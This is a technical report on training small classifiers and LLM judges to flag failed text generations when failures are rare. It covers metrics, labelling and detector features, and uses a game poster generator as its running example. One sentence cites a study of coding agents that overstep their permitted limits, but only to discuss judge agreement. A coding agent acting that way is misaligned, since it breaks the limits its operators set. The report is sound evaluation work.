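# Training small classifiers to detect failed text generations when failures are rare

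## What a failure detector does, and why failures are scarce

A failure detector is a small trained classifier that checks the output of a text generator, usually a language model, before a person reads it. The detector takes the output, sometimes together with the request behind it, and scores how likely it is to be a failure, meaning that it does not meet a standard the developers have written down. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the detector flags the output. Otherwise the output goes to the reader.

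The standard can be nearly anything that people can apply with some consistency, such as a rule that a summary must contain no invented figures or that a quiz question must have exactly one right answer. A detector is worth building when the generator usually but not always meets the standard and nobody is available to read each output before it reaches the user.

### Format checks, judges and reward models

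Many systems already run a format check, a fixed rule about the shape of the output, which might require that the text parses as JSON (a common notation for structured data) and that a quantity is a whole number. Such rules are exact and take little compute, so it makes sense to apply them first, but they don't check whether the content is correct. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), even models that followed the required structure more than 97% of the time got 17 to 31% of the values wrong. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of language models that take orders, found that enforcing a structure did little to improve semantic accuracy. One large model got the meaning right in 81.3% of cases with the structure enforced and 83.0% with a prompt alone.

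A judge, which is a large language model prompted to grade the output, does look at content, but it is expensive and slow. *DTScribe* (2026) describes a pipeline that reports on digital twins, which are software replicas of physical systems. Adding a judge loop raised processing time from 317.5 to 905.1 seconds and improved accuracy by around 2%, and the paper advises against using a judge where speed matters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three of the cheaper LLM judges with two classifier-like models, which return probabilities over a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long, yet each classifier was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. These results are encouraging for classifiers, but less so for small ones, because one of the two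 has 27 billion parameters and both ran as online services.

Reward models, which developers use to train language models, are built more like detectors. A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt and learns to give the higher score to the answer that people preferred. In the standard form set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* is σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every score would change none of the predictions. No particular score therefore means "good enough", which is what a detector has to decide. The closest type to a detector is the less common outcome reward model, which learns from single answers labelled correct or incorrect.

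A flag is useful only if the system acts on it. The system usually retries, running the generator again on the same request with enough randomness to produce a different text. *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (2026) describes a more directed method for clinical data, in which a rule-based validator lists the faulty fields and the model uses that list to regenerate the output. After at most three rounds, an unresolved case would go to a human reviewer. A video game has no reviewer, so its last resort would be a stock text written in advance. Depending on the response, a false alarm can waste anything from a second of computing to a professional's time.

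### A generator of propaganda posters

The recurring example in the rest of this report is DefameLM, a small language model that Munk, Valdivia and Burelli described in January 2026. It writes propaganda posters for a medieval role-playing game where characters fight over reputations. The model receives a structured description of the attacker and the target, some damaging facts, an audience and an angle. In one case, a knight attacks a noblewoman before an audience of soldiers. The facts are that her competitiveness wrecked a diplomatic mission and that she is addicted to political manoeuvring, and the angle is bad family lineage. The output is a poster of 100 to 200 words.

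The game had to run on a player's own computer, without a cloud service, and take no more than about five seconds per poster. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, by continuing its training on 1,440 posters by GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. They held out another 360 inputs for evaluation. They compared three versions of the fine-tuned model, which store each parameter in 16, 8 or 4 bits; using fewer bits saves memory and time but may reduce quality.

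GPT-4o also judged the posters. It applied seven pass-or-fail criteria, including whether the poster conveyed the angle, worked in all the facts coherently and stayed within the medieval setting. A poster had to meet all seven to pass, so even a well-written one would fail if it left out the wrecked mission.

| Version | Memory | Judged pass rate (± standard error) | Failures among 360 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
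| 16-bit | 2.48 GB | 92.5% ± 1.4 | 27 |
| 8-bit | 1.32 GB | 94.2% ± 1.2 | 21 |
| 4-bit | 0.81 GB | 78% ± 2.2 | about 79 |

The gap between the 16-bit and 8-bit versions is within noise (p = 0.41), while the 4-bit version is clearly worse. GPT-4o's own posters passed 98% of the time. One judge gave these verdicts, and a human annotator was stricter.

The finished game cannot use that judge, because GPT-4o runs in the cloud. In the first version of their paper, Munk and colleagues suggested replacing it with lightweight discriminators (detectors) or ensemble classifiers, which combine the verdicts of several classifiers. They also warned that a high pass rate yields few failures for training. In a later version, they call local quality assessment an open question. Their guideline for the generator was 2 GB of memory. If a detector had to share that allowance with the generator's 8-bit version,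 it would have roughly 0.7 GB.

### How few failures there are

If a developer judges N outputs and a share π of them fail, the developer collects πN failures, and everyone working on the generator is trying to lower π. The 8-bit version produced 21 failures in 360 posters. Setting aside a fifth of those failures for testing leaves about 17 for training and 4 for testing. With four test cases, the measured share of failures caught can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Collecting 500 failures at the same rate would require judging around 8,600 posters.

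The failures are also unevenly spread. On three of the seven criteria (writing quality, fit to the audience and aim at the right target), the judge passed every poster from every version, so a detector trained on these verdicts would see no examples of those failures. Munk and colleagues also generated 100 posters for each of 50 inputs. With the 8-bit version, posters for the hardest input passed about 21% of the time, while those for a quarter of the inputs passed at least 99% of the time. This experiment produced many more failures than the first, but most came from a small group of inputs. A detector presumably learns less from the fiftieth bad poster about one noblewoman than from the first about someone else.

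As a generator improves, it produces fewer failures for training a detector. *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes English questions for American schools. In its production run, an automated evaluator passed 97.8% of 9,074 questions, leaving about 200 failures. Of the 2,644 multiple-choice questions, 23 failed. Earlier, weaker versions of a generator produce more failures, but these may not resemble the ones that remain after it improves.

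### Measuring a detector when failures are rare

A hypothetical detector checks 1,000 outputs, 60 of which are failures, a rate close to that of the 8-bit poster model. It flags 80% of the failures and 5% of the good outputs.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Good outputs | 47 | 893 | 940 |
| Total | 95 | 905 | 1,000 |

The share of failures that the detector flags is its recall, r = 48/60 = 0.8. The 12 failures it accepts are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of good outputs that it flags, f = 47/940 = 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are failures, 48/95 or about 51%. About half of the flags are wrong because good outputs outnumber failures nearly sixteen to one, so even a 5% false-alarm rate produces almost as many false alarms (47) as correct flags (48).

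Precision therefore depends on the generator as well as on the detector:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

If its recall r and false-positive rate f stayed the same, this detector would have 82% precision on outputs from the 4-bit poster model, which fails 22% of the time, but 25% on outputs from a generator that fails 2% of the time.

Accuracy, the share of all outputs that the detector sorts correctly, is (48 + 893)/1,000 = 94.1%, barely above the 94.0% from accepting everything. But the detector reduces the failures that users receive from 60 in 1,000 outputs to 12 in 905, or 1.3%, before counting whatever replaces the flagged outputs. Accuracy hardly changes because each caught failure adds one correct decision and each false alarm removes one. A detector is therefore more accurate than accepting everything only when more than half of its flags are right. A detector with a precision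 of 40% would be less accurate, but it may still be well worth using if a retry takes little time or compute.

The 2026 survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* raises the same problem with judges, because a judge that usually approves can look accurate when defects are rare. One remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of good outputs accepted. By this measure, the invented detector scores 87.5% and accepting everything scores 50%.

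Chen and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 40,000 of their evaluator's verdicts and tested it on 3,593 others, of which 6.7% were failures. The model matched the evaluator's verdict 93.4% of the time, when passing every text would have matched it 93.3% of the time. It caught only 8.3% of the failures, about 20 out of 240. A later training recipe raised recall to 63.1%, but precision fell to 15.2%, or roughly 850 false alarms, and agreement dropped to 73.9%. The first model has much higher agreement, but it would be close to useless as a detector. Whether the second is any better depends on how much harm its false alarms would do.

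All of these figures are for a single threshold. Lowering it flags more outputs, which raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. Two common measures summarise performance across all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the curve of recall against false-alarm rate, equals the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random good output. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and random guessing gets about the failure rate, which is 0.06 in the table.

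AUROC and AUPRC can differ greatly for the same detector. Suppose the invented detector produced only two scores, one for everything it flags and one for everything it accepts. Its AUROC would be 0.875 and its AUPRC about 0.42. If the generator improved until only 2% of its outputs failed, with r and f unchanged, the AUROC would still be 0.875, but the AUPRC would fall to about 0.20. AUPRC figures from test sets with different failure rates are therefore not comparable, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that most flags will be right.

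## Defining a failure and labelling outputs

A detector learns the standard used to label its training data, so the developers have to write that standard down and then apply it to many outputs. "A good propaganda poster" is too vague a standard, because two careful readers could disagree about the same poster without either being wrong.

### From a vague standard to pass/fail criteria

Munk, Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *High-quality generation of dynamic game content via small language models*, gave their judge seven pass-or-fail questions:

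1. Does the poster follow the instructions overall?
2. Does it convey the intended angle?
3. Does it work in every damaging fact coherently?
4. Does it keep to the constraints and the medieval world, without invented facts or inappropriate language?
5. Is the writing good and consistent in style?
6. Does it suit the intended audience?
7. Does it attack the right person?

The first four questions overlap on purpose. A poster that mishandles one of the facts often muddles its angle too, so if the judge misses the failure on one question, it may catch it on another. But because a poster must pass all seven questions, the judge's false alarms add up. If the judge wrongly failed 1% of good posters on each question, independently of the others, then 1 − 0.99⁷ = 6.8% of good posters would fail overall. With a true failure rate of 6%, these false alarms would make up at least half of the "fail" labels.

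hamel.dev's *Why do you recommend binary (pass/fail) evaluations instead of 1-5 ratings* (2025) recommends pass/fail labels over a scale of 1 to 5, which developers often prefer because it seems to hold more information. It argues that people disagree about the difference between a 3 and a 4, and choose middle scores to avoid hard decisions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which narrow yes-or-no criteria significantly improved agreement between raters.

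Splitting up a standard doesn't always help, though. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement between people and judges tended to fall when criteria were complex or when the rule for combining them was conservative. The effect of a change also depended on the judge. For one essay question, adding context and three scored examples raised GPT-4o's agreement with people about word choice from 0.45 to 0.55, but lowered Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.55 to 0.51. These figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the same ordering. It therefore makes sense to test criteria with the judge that will apply them.

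The outputs are the best source of criteria for failure. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a guide for developers, recommends reading at least 30 outputs and writing free notes on anything that looks wrong before drafting a detailed rubric. It then recommends grouping the notes into kinds of failure and reading more outputs, to a total of 100 or more, until new ones show no new kinds of failure. People who start from a checklist tend to overlook problems that aren't on it.

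Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, give an example of what happens when a rubric omits some kinds of failure. They studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, with a judge whose rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. Human reviewers confirmed 30 recurring problems, and the rubric had no category for 15 of them, such as losing track of the customer's cart. The judge's free-text notes described faulty carts or order confirmations in 114 conversations, but it scored 113 of these under brand voice.

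Storing a judge's answer on each criterion separately takes almost no extra work, and it is useful because judges are much better at some criteria than at others. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges applied seven criteria to chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement with a human consensus ranged from 0.34 to 1.00, depending on the criterion and the judge. With separate labels, a developer can give people the criteria the judge applies unreliably and leave the rest to the judge. The developer can also drop a criterion later without judging everything again.

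### How strict the standard is

How rare failures are depends partly on the standard the developers set. Munk scored 400 posters by hand. There were four for each of 100 inputs, one by GPT-4o and one by each version of DefameLM. Each poster was scored 0, 0.33, 0.66 or 1 on each criterion. It met the moderate standard if all its scores were at least 0.66, and the strict standard only if they were all 1.

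| Generator | Pass rate, GPT-4o as judge | Pass rate, human, moderate | Pass rate, human, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 92% | 67% |
| 16-bit | 92.5% | 80% | 35% |
| 8-bit | 94.2% | 80% | 45% |
| 4-bit | 78% | 53% | 20% |

GPT-4o marked about one in seventeen 8-bit posters as failures. By the moderate human standard one in five failed, and by the strict standard more than half did, so passes were rarer than failures. Collecting 500 failures would take around 900 posters under the strict standard, compared with 8,600 under GPT-4o's labels. The scale exaggerates this difference somewhat because the human scores seldom reached full marks.

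Choosing the strict standard just because it produces more training data would be a mistake. Almost two-thirds of the 8-bit posters that failed the strict standard met the moderate one, so if players would be happy with moderate quality, most of the detector's flags would be unnecessary. But developers whose lenient judge passed 94% of outputs may have more failures to learn from than they think.

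This comparison was possible only because the scores were graded. *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps* argues for pass/fail labels, partly because stakeholders who request finer scores so that they can adjust the pass threshold later never do. That may be true of most products, but near misses are worth knowing about when failures are scarce. A reasonable compromise is a pass/fail label with an extra flag for close calls.

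### How well the judges matched the human

Munk and colleagues compared these human verdicts with those of several judges, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the share of outputs on which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each marks an output as failed. Kappa was low in both comparisons, at 0.155 between the human and GPT-4o and 0.284 between the human and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

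The direction of the disagreements is more informative. Claude Sonnet 4 passed posters that the human failed about as often as it failed posters that the human passed, whereas GPT-4o mostly passed posters that the human failed. For the 8-bit version, Munk and colleagues report that the human's failure rate was 5.1 times GPT-4o's. That ratio would mean GPT-4o caught at most a fifth of the failures the human identified. The rates in the table give a higher limit of about 30%.

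Claude's agreement in these figures depends on the prompt as well as the model. It improved substantially after the researchers removed an instruction to be strict and explained the genre. The only human annotator was the first author, so nobody knows how well a second person would have agreed with their labels.

Of two cheaper judges, one was too lenient and the other too strict. GPT-4o-mini passed nearly everything, so its labels would include almost no failures to train on. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 20% of the posters, mainly because it passed just 22% on the fourth criterion, where the human passed 95%. The human, applying a moderate standard, failed about 24% of the 400 posters, so at least 70% of Haiku's "fail" verdicts must have been wrong by that standard.

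The separate criteria made it easy to find the cause of Haiku's errors. They also suggest that GPT-4o missed problems with writing quality, because it passed every output on that criterion while the human and Claude Sonnet 4 both found weaknesses, especially in the 4-bit version. A judge that reports no failures on a criterion may be unable to detect them.

### Why kappa falls when one label dominates

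Kappa is hard to interpret when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 2% of good outputs. Its kappa against the true labels depends on how common failures are:

| True failure rate | Agreement (Pₒ) | Chance agreement (Pₑ) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 50.0% | 0.78 |
| 6% | 96.9% | 88.1% | 0.74 |
| 1% | 97.8% | 96.3% | 0.41 |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. When nearly everything passes, two raters would agree on most outputs by chance, so a few disagreements are enough to bring their agreement much of the way down from perfect to the chance level.

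For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, and PABAK, which is 2Pₒ − 1, instead of kappa. *VABench* (2026) reports AC1 beside kappa. Both alternatives can be misleadingly high when failures are rare. At a 6% failure rate, a judge that passes every output detects no failures and has a kappa of 0, but it scores 0.94 on AC1 and 0.88 on PABAK.

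A low kappa can indicate a real problem even when imbalance partly explains it. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of coding agents that overstep their limits, the judge Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human labels on violations in reading files, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two much rarer kinds. The paper attributes the negative values largely to rarity, but they also suggest that the judge found few or none of the rare violations that people found. Two raters who each mark 2 outputs in 100, and never the same ones, agree 96% of the time and have a kappa of −0.02.

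*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy instead, which is 89% at every failure rate for the judge in the table. It is still best to report recall and the false-alarm rate separately, because they affect the labels very differently.

### Wrong labels collect among the failures

If that judge labels 1,000 outputs of which 60 are failures, it correctly labels 48 of the failures and misses 12. It also wrongly fails 2% of the 940 good outputs, or about 19. As a result, 28% of its 67 "fail" labels are wrong, compared with 1.3% of its 933 "pass" labels. The "fail" labels are less reliable because good outputs far outnumber failures, so even a 2% error rate on good outputs produces many false alarms relative to the 48 failures caught.

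At a failure rate of 2%, 55% of the same judge's "fail" labels would be wrong. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case at Pinterest, where an LLM labels content every day. If one item in a thousand breaks a rule, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detected violations false. The Pinterest team therefore adjusts its prompts to minimise false alarms while keeping recall above a set level.

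Wrong labels also distort test results. A perfect detector would flag exactly the 60 true failures, but scored against this judge's labels it would appear to have a recall of 72% (48 of 67) and a precision of 80% (48 of 60). Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the same effect for medical images. When 10% of patients had a disease, and the labeller found all of them but also wrongly marked 10% of healthy patients as having it, a perfect diagnostic model appeared to catch only about 53% of cases.

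A detector trained on a judge's labels may also learn to repeat the judge's false alarms, and a test that uses the same judge would count those as correct.

### Recovering the true failure rate

Although the individual labels are unreliable, a developer who knows the judge's two error rates can work out the true failure rate, π. Here r and f stand for the judge's recall and false-alarm rate. The share of outputs that the judge fails, q, consists of the failures it catches and the good outputs it wrongly fails:

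q = πr + (1 − π)f = f + π(r − f)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the example, q is 0.0668, and (0.0668 − 0.02)/(0.80 − 0.02) = 0.06, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. The judge's uncorrected rate of 6.7% was close to the true rate because its misses and false alarms partly cancelled, yet 28% of its "fail" labels were wrong. A plausible failure rate is therefore no evidence that the labels are good. The correction fixes only the rate and doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

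Several recent papers apply the formula to LLM judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for a judge's pass rate, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states it for a failure rate, provided r is larger than f. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues normally report the uncorrected rate and apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the example, f is almost a third of the measured rate.

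In practice, r and f are estimates from a sample that people have also labelled, and the estimate of r is poor when failures are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting uncertainty. Suppose people label 200 random outputs, 12 of them failures, and the judge labels another 10,000. The formula then gives a corrected failure rate of 6% ± 3.0 percentage points. Counting the failures in the 200 human labels alone would give 6% ± 3.3 points, so the judge's 10,000 labels reduce the uncertainty only slightly.

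Lee and colleagues show that the correction helps most when about half the outputs pass. Their result implies that, at a 6% failure rate, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and good outputs must be right more than 95% of the time to improve on the human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots, was accurate enough to improve on the human labels there.

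The formula can also give a negative rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge that decided whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar had a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. Whenever it labelled less than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the corrected rate was negative and the researchers set it to zero. No correction can recover a failure rate from a check that never reports a failure. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the automatic check on the ordering agent failed none of 100 conversations, though people confirmed 23 defects in them.

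A judge's error rates can also differ between generators, which is harder to notice. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examined judges that graded two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, r − f was 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Using one model's error rates to correct the results for both could reverse which model appeared better, with high apparent confidence.

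The poster study shows signs of the same problem. If GPT-4o's r and f were the same for all versions, the ratio of the human's failure rate to GPT-4o's would be higher for the 4-bit version, which fails more often, than for the 8-bit version. But the ratio was 3.3 for the 4-bit version and 5.1 for the 8-bit version. GPT-4o apparently judges the two versions' posters with different accuracy, although the 8-bit ratio is based on only a handful of failures. Anyone who changes the generator should measure the judge's r and f again.

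### A labelling procedure

These problems suggest using a judge to find likely failures and people to confirm them. Two people first label a random sample of outputs independently, one criterion at a time. They then discuss their disagreements and rewrite any criterion that caused several. Huynh and colleagues found that judges agreed more with people where people agreed more with each other, so this step should improve the judge's labels too.

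hamel.dev suggests 100 to 200 labels for each kind of failure, ideally with 30 to 50 failures in both the set used to refine the judge and the set used to test it. A random sample of 200 outputs contains only about 12 failures at a 6% failure rate, so most of the failures will have to come from the judge's suggestions.

If people are going to check the judge's suggestions, some false alarms are acceptable. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 outputs, 83 of them violations. The first judge flagged 196 outputs, of which 63 were violations, and the second flagged 116, of which 47 were. Without checking, the second judge's labels would be more accurate, though 59% of its flags were wrong. With checking, the first judge yields 16 more violations for 80 more checks, which seems worthwhile when failures are so hard to find.

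People should then re-check every "fail" label. In the running example, this means reading 67 of the 1,000 outputs, and it removes the 19 false failures. Labels assigned by humans need re-checking too. In one batch of Zhang and colleagues' conversations, reviewers raised 147 suspected problems, and only 85 remained after a second check intended to refute each one. According to Dobi and colleagues, false alarms at Pinterest are usually borderline cases, which makes them useful for clarifying the written rules.

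Re-checking the outputs labelled as failures won't find the 12 failures that the judge passed, so people also need to read a random sample of the outputs it labelled "pass". Suppose they read 200 of the 933 and find 3 failures. Each sampled output represents between four and five of the 933, so the judge probably missed about 14 failures and its recall is around 77%. Even if they found none, the judge could still have missed 14 failures, because that number is within the 95% confidence limit.

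The developer can also sample outputs that the judge labels inconsistently when queried repeatedly. Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) show in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* that concentrating repeat queries on the most variable cases can almost halve the number of queries needed for a given accuracy. Failures from this sample are useful for training, but the developer should leave them out when estimating the failure rate.

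Finally, the developer splits the data into training and test sets by prompt, keeping all outputs from one input in the same set. In the poster study, the same inputs tended to be difficult for every version, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between the 8-bit and 16-bit versions. Different versions can also produce nearly identical outputs. For the noblewoman with the failed diplomatic mission, the 8-bit and 16-bit posters had the same title and opening sentences. If one were in the training set and the other in the test set, a detector could score well just by memorizing details about the noblewoman. Any examples in the judge's prompt also belong with the training data.

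## Choosing what the detector reads and which small model to train

Once the outputs are labeled, the developer chooses what the detector reads and which kind of model turns it into a score. The choice depends first on access to the generator. A developer who calls a closed model over the internet may receive only text, while one who ships the generator with the product, as with DefameLM, can also record the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) and the numbers inside the network during generation.

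Most small classifiers need features, a fixed list of numbers describing each output. Extra access usually gives better features, but every signal misses some failures. Two fluent but bad posters are useful test cases. One leaves out the noblewoman's wrecked diplomatic mission, and the other accuses her of a theft that isn't in the input.

### The output text alone

A simple way to turn text into features is TF-IDF, which gives each word a weight that rises with its count in the output and falls with the number of outputs that contain it. "The" counts for little, while "smartphone" in a medieval poster counts for a lot. Logistic regression multiplies each feature x by a learned weight w, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

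p(failure) = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Scoring a text takes a tiny fraction of the time needed to generate it, and the developer can read the detector's weights to see which words raise the score.

Length alone can be a strong feature. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors of hallucinations (statements that are false or that the source material doesn't support). One likely reason is that a longer answer contains more statements that could be wrong. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate was 27% in the shortest fifth of its answers and 85% in the longest fifth.

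*HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, predicted hallucinations from answer length with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding the model's confidence and two descriptions of the case raised this only to 0.858. But on narrow questions with uniformly short answers, length had an AUROC of 0.449, slightly worse than guessing. Posters are all 100 to 200 words long, so length probably helps little with them. Length is still a useful baseline, because a complicated detector that barely beats it adds little.

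*Generate, Filter, and Rank* (Challa, Upasani and colleagues, 2019) describes a text-only detector that Facebook researchers built to stop a dialogue system from giving ungrammatical weather forecasts. They collected 33,000 responses from four generators and had crowdworkers label them. About 44% were ungrammatical, often because of repeated words, as in "with cloudy skies with snow showers".

They compared two classifiers. The first used an n-gram model, trained on human-written forecasts, to estimate how likely each word was given the few words before it. For each response they computed the mean, minimum, maximum, median and spread of these probabilities, and the share that fell in each tenth of the range from 0 to 1. They fed these features into gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The second was a convolutional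 neural network (CNN), which learns directly from sequences of two to five words.

Before training, the researchers replaced places, dates and numbers with placeholders to keep the classifiers from learning about particular towns instead of sentences. The same method would suit posters, where a detector could otherwise learn that one character's name predicts failure.

Challa and colleagues then chose thresholds at which 98% of the accepted responses were grammatical. At those thresholds, the trees accepted 63.8% of the good responses and the CNN accepted 71.9%, or 72.8% if it also received the generator's name. The best version therefore had a false-alarm rate of about 27% and, judging by the make-up of the test set, caught about 98% of the failures.

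Those rates were useful when 42% of the test responses were failures. On a generator with a 6% failure rate, a detector with the same recall and false-alarm rate would flag 31% of all outputs, and fewer than one in five of those flags would be correct.

The system also ranked several candidate responses and chose the best. With ranking alone, the top choice was ungrammatical 29.4% of the time. Filtering with the CNN first reduced this to 2.4%. Ranking alone could not have matched this, because around 12% of the weather scenarios had no grammatical candidate. For those cases, Challa and colleagues suggested a stock reply such as "Here's your weather forecast" beside a card with the details.

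Their most useful result for anyone short of failures is that grammatical errors made by students of English didn't help the CNN detect the generators' errors. They trained the same CNN on a large public collection of the students' errors and tested it on the forecasts. At its best threshold, only 56.8% of the responses it accepted were grammatical, compared with 57.8% of all responses. Adding the students' errors to the weather data also made the CNN worse, cutting the share of good responses it accepted from 71.9% to 52.5%. The two kinds of errors had little in common. For example, students rarely repeat "with" the way the generators did.

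The trees had a related weakness. They missed "1 degrees" because human-written forecasts contained the same mistake, so the n-gram model did not score it as unusual.

Neither of the two test posters would look unusual to a text-only detector, because the detector isn't given the facts each poster should contain. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that signals from a response's wording were worst at detecting confabulations, since a confabulated response has no verbal cue. Text alone works best for problems visible in the text itself, such as repetition, broken sentences and modern words in a medieval setting.

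### The output together with its input

A detector that receives the request along with the generated text can compare them. In *RAGulator*, Poey, Liu and Zhong (2025) built detectors for a bank whose language models answer questions from retrieved documents. They count a sentence as a failure if the documents don't support it.

Two of their detectors use features that compare each generated sentence with the documents:

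- the share of its words that also appear in the documents
- how probable its words and word pairs are, given their frequencies in the documents
- its greatest similarity to any document sentence, measured between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning
- the highest relevance score from a reranker, a small model that search systems use to match queries with passages

These features go into boosted trees or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data.

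Taking the greatest similarity makes sense for invented claims, since one supporting sentence is enough. It would catch the theft in the poster but not the missing mission, because every sentence in that poster could be well supported. To find omissions, the developer should reverse the comparison. For each fact in the input, the detector finds the most similar sentence in the poster, and then takes the lowest of these values:

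coverage = min over facts ( max over sentences similarity(fact, sentence) )

A low value suggests that at least one fact is missing. An average would hide one omission if the poster included several other facts.

Poey and colleagues also fine-tuned encoders, language models that process a whole text at once to classify it instead of continuing it. An encoder takes the sentence and documents as raw text and needs no hand-made features. Many encoders accept only 512 tokens, so the researchers split long documents into pieces and flagged a sentence only if no piece supported it.

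They trained on about 74,000 pairs, most of which they made automatically, for example by matching summaries with unrelated articles. They tested on public data and on 570 hand-labelled answers from the bank. The table gives AUROC for three of their detectors and for a prompted judge, Llama 3.1 70B. MRPC is a public set of sentence pairs that are similar but do not always mean the same thing.

| Detector | Sustainability answers (386) | Credit-policy answers (184) | MRPC pairs | Sentences per second |
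|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.897 | 0.896 | 0.760 | 2.0 |
| Boosted trees | 0.890 | 0.897 | 0.765 | 2.0 |
| DeBERTa encoder | 0.870 | 0.901 | 0.937 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, prompted | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.659 | 3.0 |

The small detectors beat the judge on the bank's own answers, and they ran on one older graphics processor while the judge needed four H100s. There were so few answers that the differences between the small detectors could easily be chance, but the encoder's lead on MRPC is far too large to be chance. Word overlap and embedding similarity barely change when a sentence swaps two names or drops a "not", so tree models that depend on them miss such errors.

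The trees are also slower than the encoder, because computing their features means running two other models. Poey and colleagues use the encoder for live requests and the random forest for batch work, where it can reuse embeddings that the search system has already computed. Computing the features would take less time for a poster, which has only a few facts to compare. The encoder has roughly 430 million parameters, which would take about 0.87 GB at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits. Only the 8-bit version would fit in the 0.7 GB or so that DefameLM leaves free.

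Between 40 and 45% of the bank's test answers were failures, so the study doesn't show how many false alarms these detectors would raise when failures are rare.

#### Small language models with adapters

A developer can also fine-tune a small language model to answer a question about the output. Goel, Dsouza and colleagues (2026), in *Luna-2*, describe a commercial system from the company Galileo. Its prompt contains the request, the output and any documents, and asks for "true" or "false". The system doesn't generate any text. It takes the model's raw scores for those two words, s_true and s_false, and converts them into a probability:

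P(true) = exp(s_true) / (exp(s_true) + exp(s_false)) = σ(s_true − s_false)

Training changes only an adapter, a set of extra weights about 3% the size of the base model. One base model in memory can therefore serve many detectors, each with its own adapter.

Speed is the clearest advantage. On an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, the 3-billion-parameter version of Luna-2 took about 150 milliseconds to process 500 tokens and 200 milliseconds to process 2,000. GPT-4.1 took around 3 seconds as a judge. Long inputs remove much of this advantage, since Luna-2 took about 20 seconds to process 100,000 tokens.

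The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. Goel and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. At judging whether documents support an answer, their fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.95, compared with 0.43 without fine-tuning and 0.96 for GPT-4.1. But about 4,400 of the 5,000 test answers were supported. If F1 treats "supported" as the class to find, a classifier that accepts every answer would score 0.94, almost as high as the fine-tuned Llama and GPT-4.1.

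The paper's other figures suggest that it does. Three of the seven base models have a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 1.00, almost exactly what a model would get by always answering "true". If so, the fine-tuned Llama caught only about half of the unsupported answers, with a false-alarm rate of 4%. That could still make a useful detector, but an F1 of 0.95 suggests a much better one.

The number of labels needed is also unclear. Goel and colleagues write that 2,000 to 5,000 examples are enough in practice, yet they describe training sets of 30,000 to 100,000.

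The adapter is still attractive for a game with little spare memory. DefameLM is already in memory, so the detector could be a second adapter on the same model, taking perhaps 40 MB. After writing a poster, the system would switch adapters and process the input and poster once more. The smallest model in the Luna-2 tests had 3 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well this would work with one billion.

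### Token probabilities

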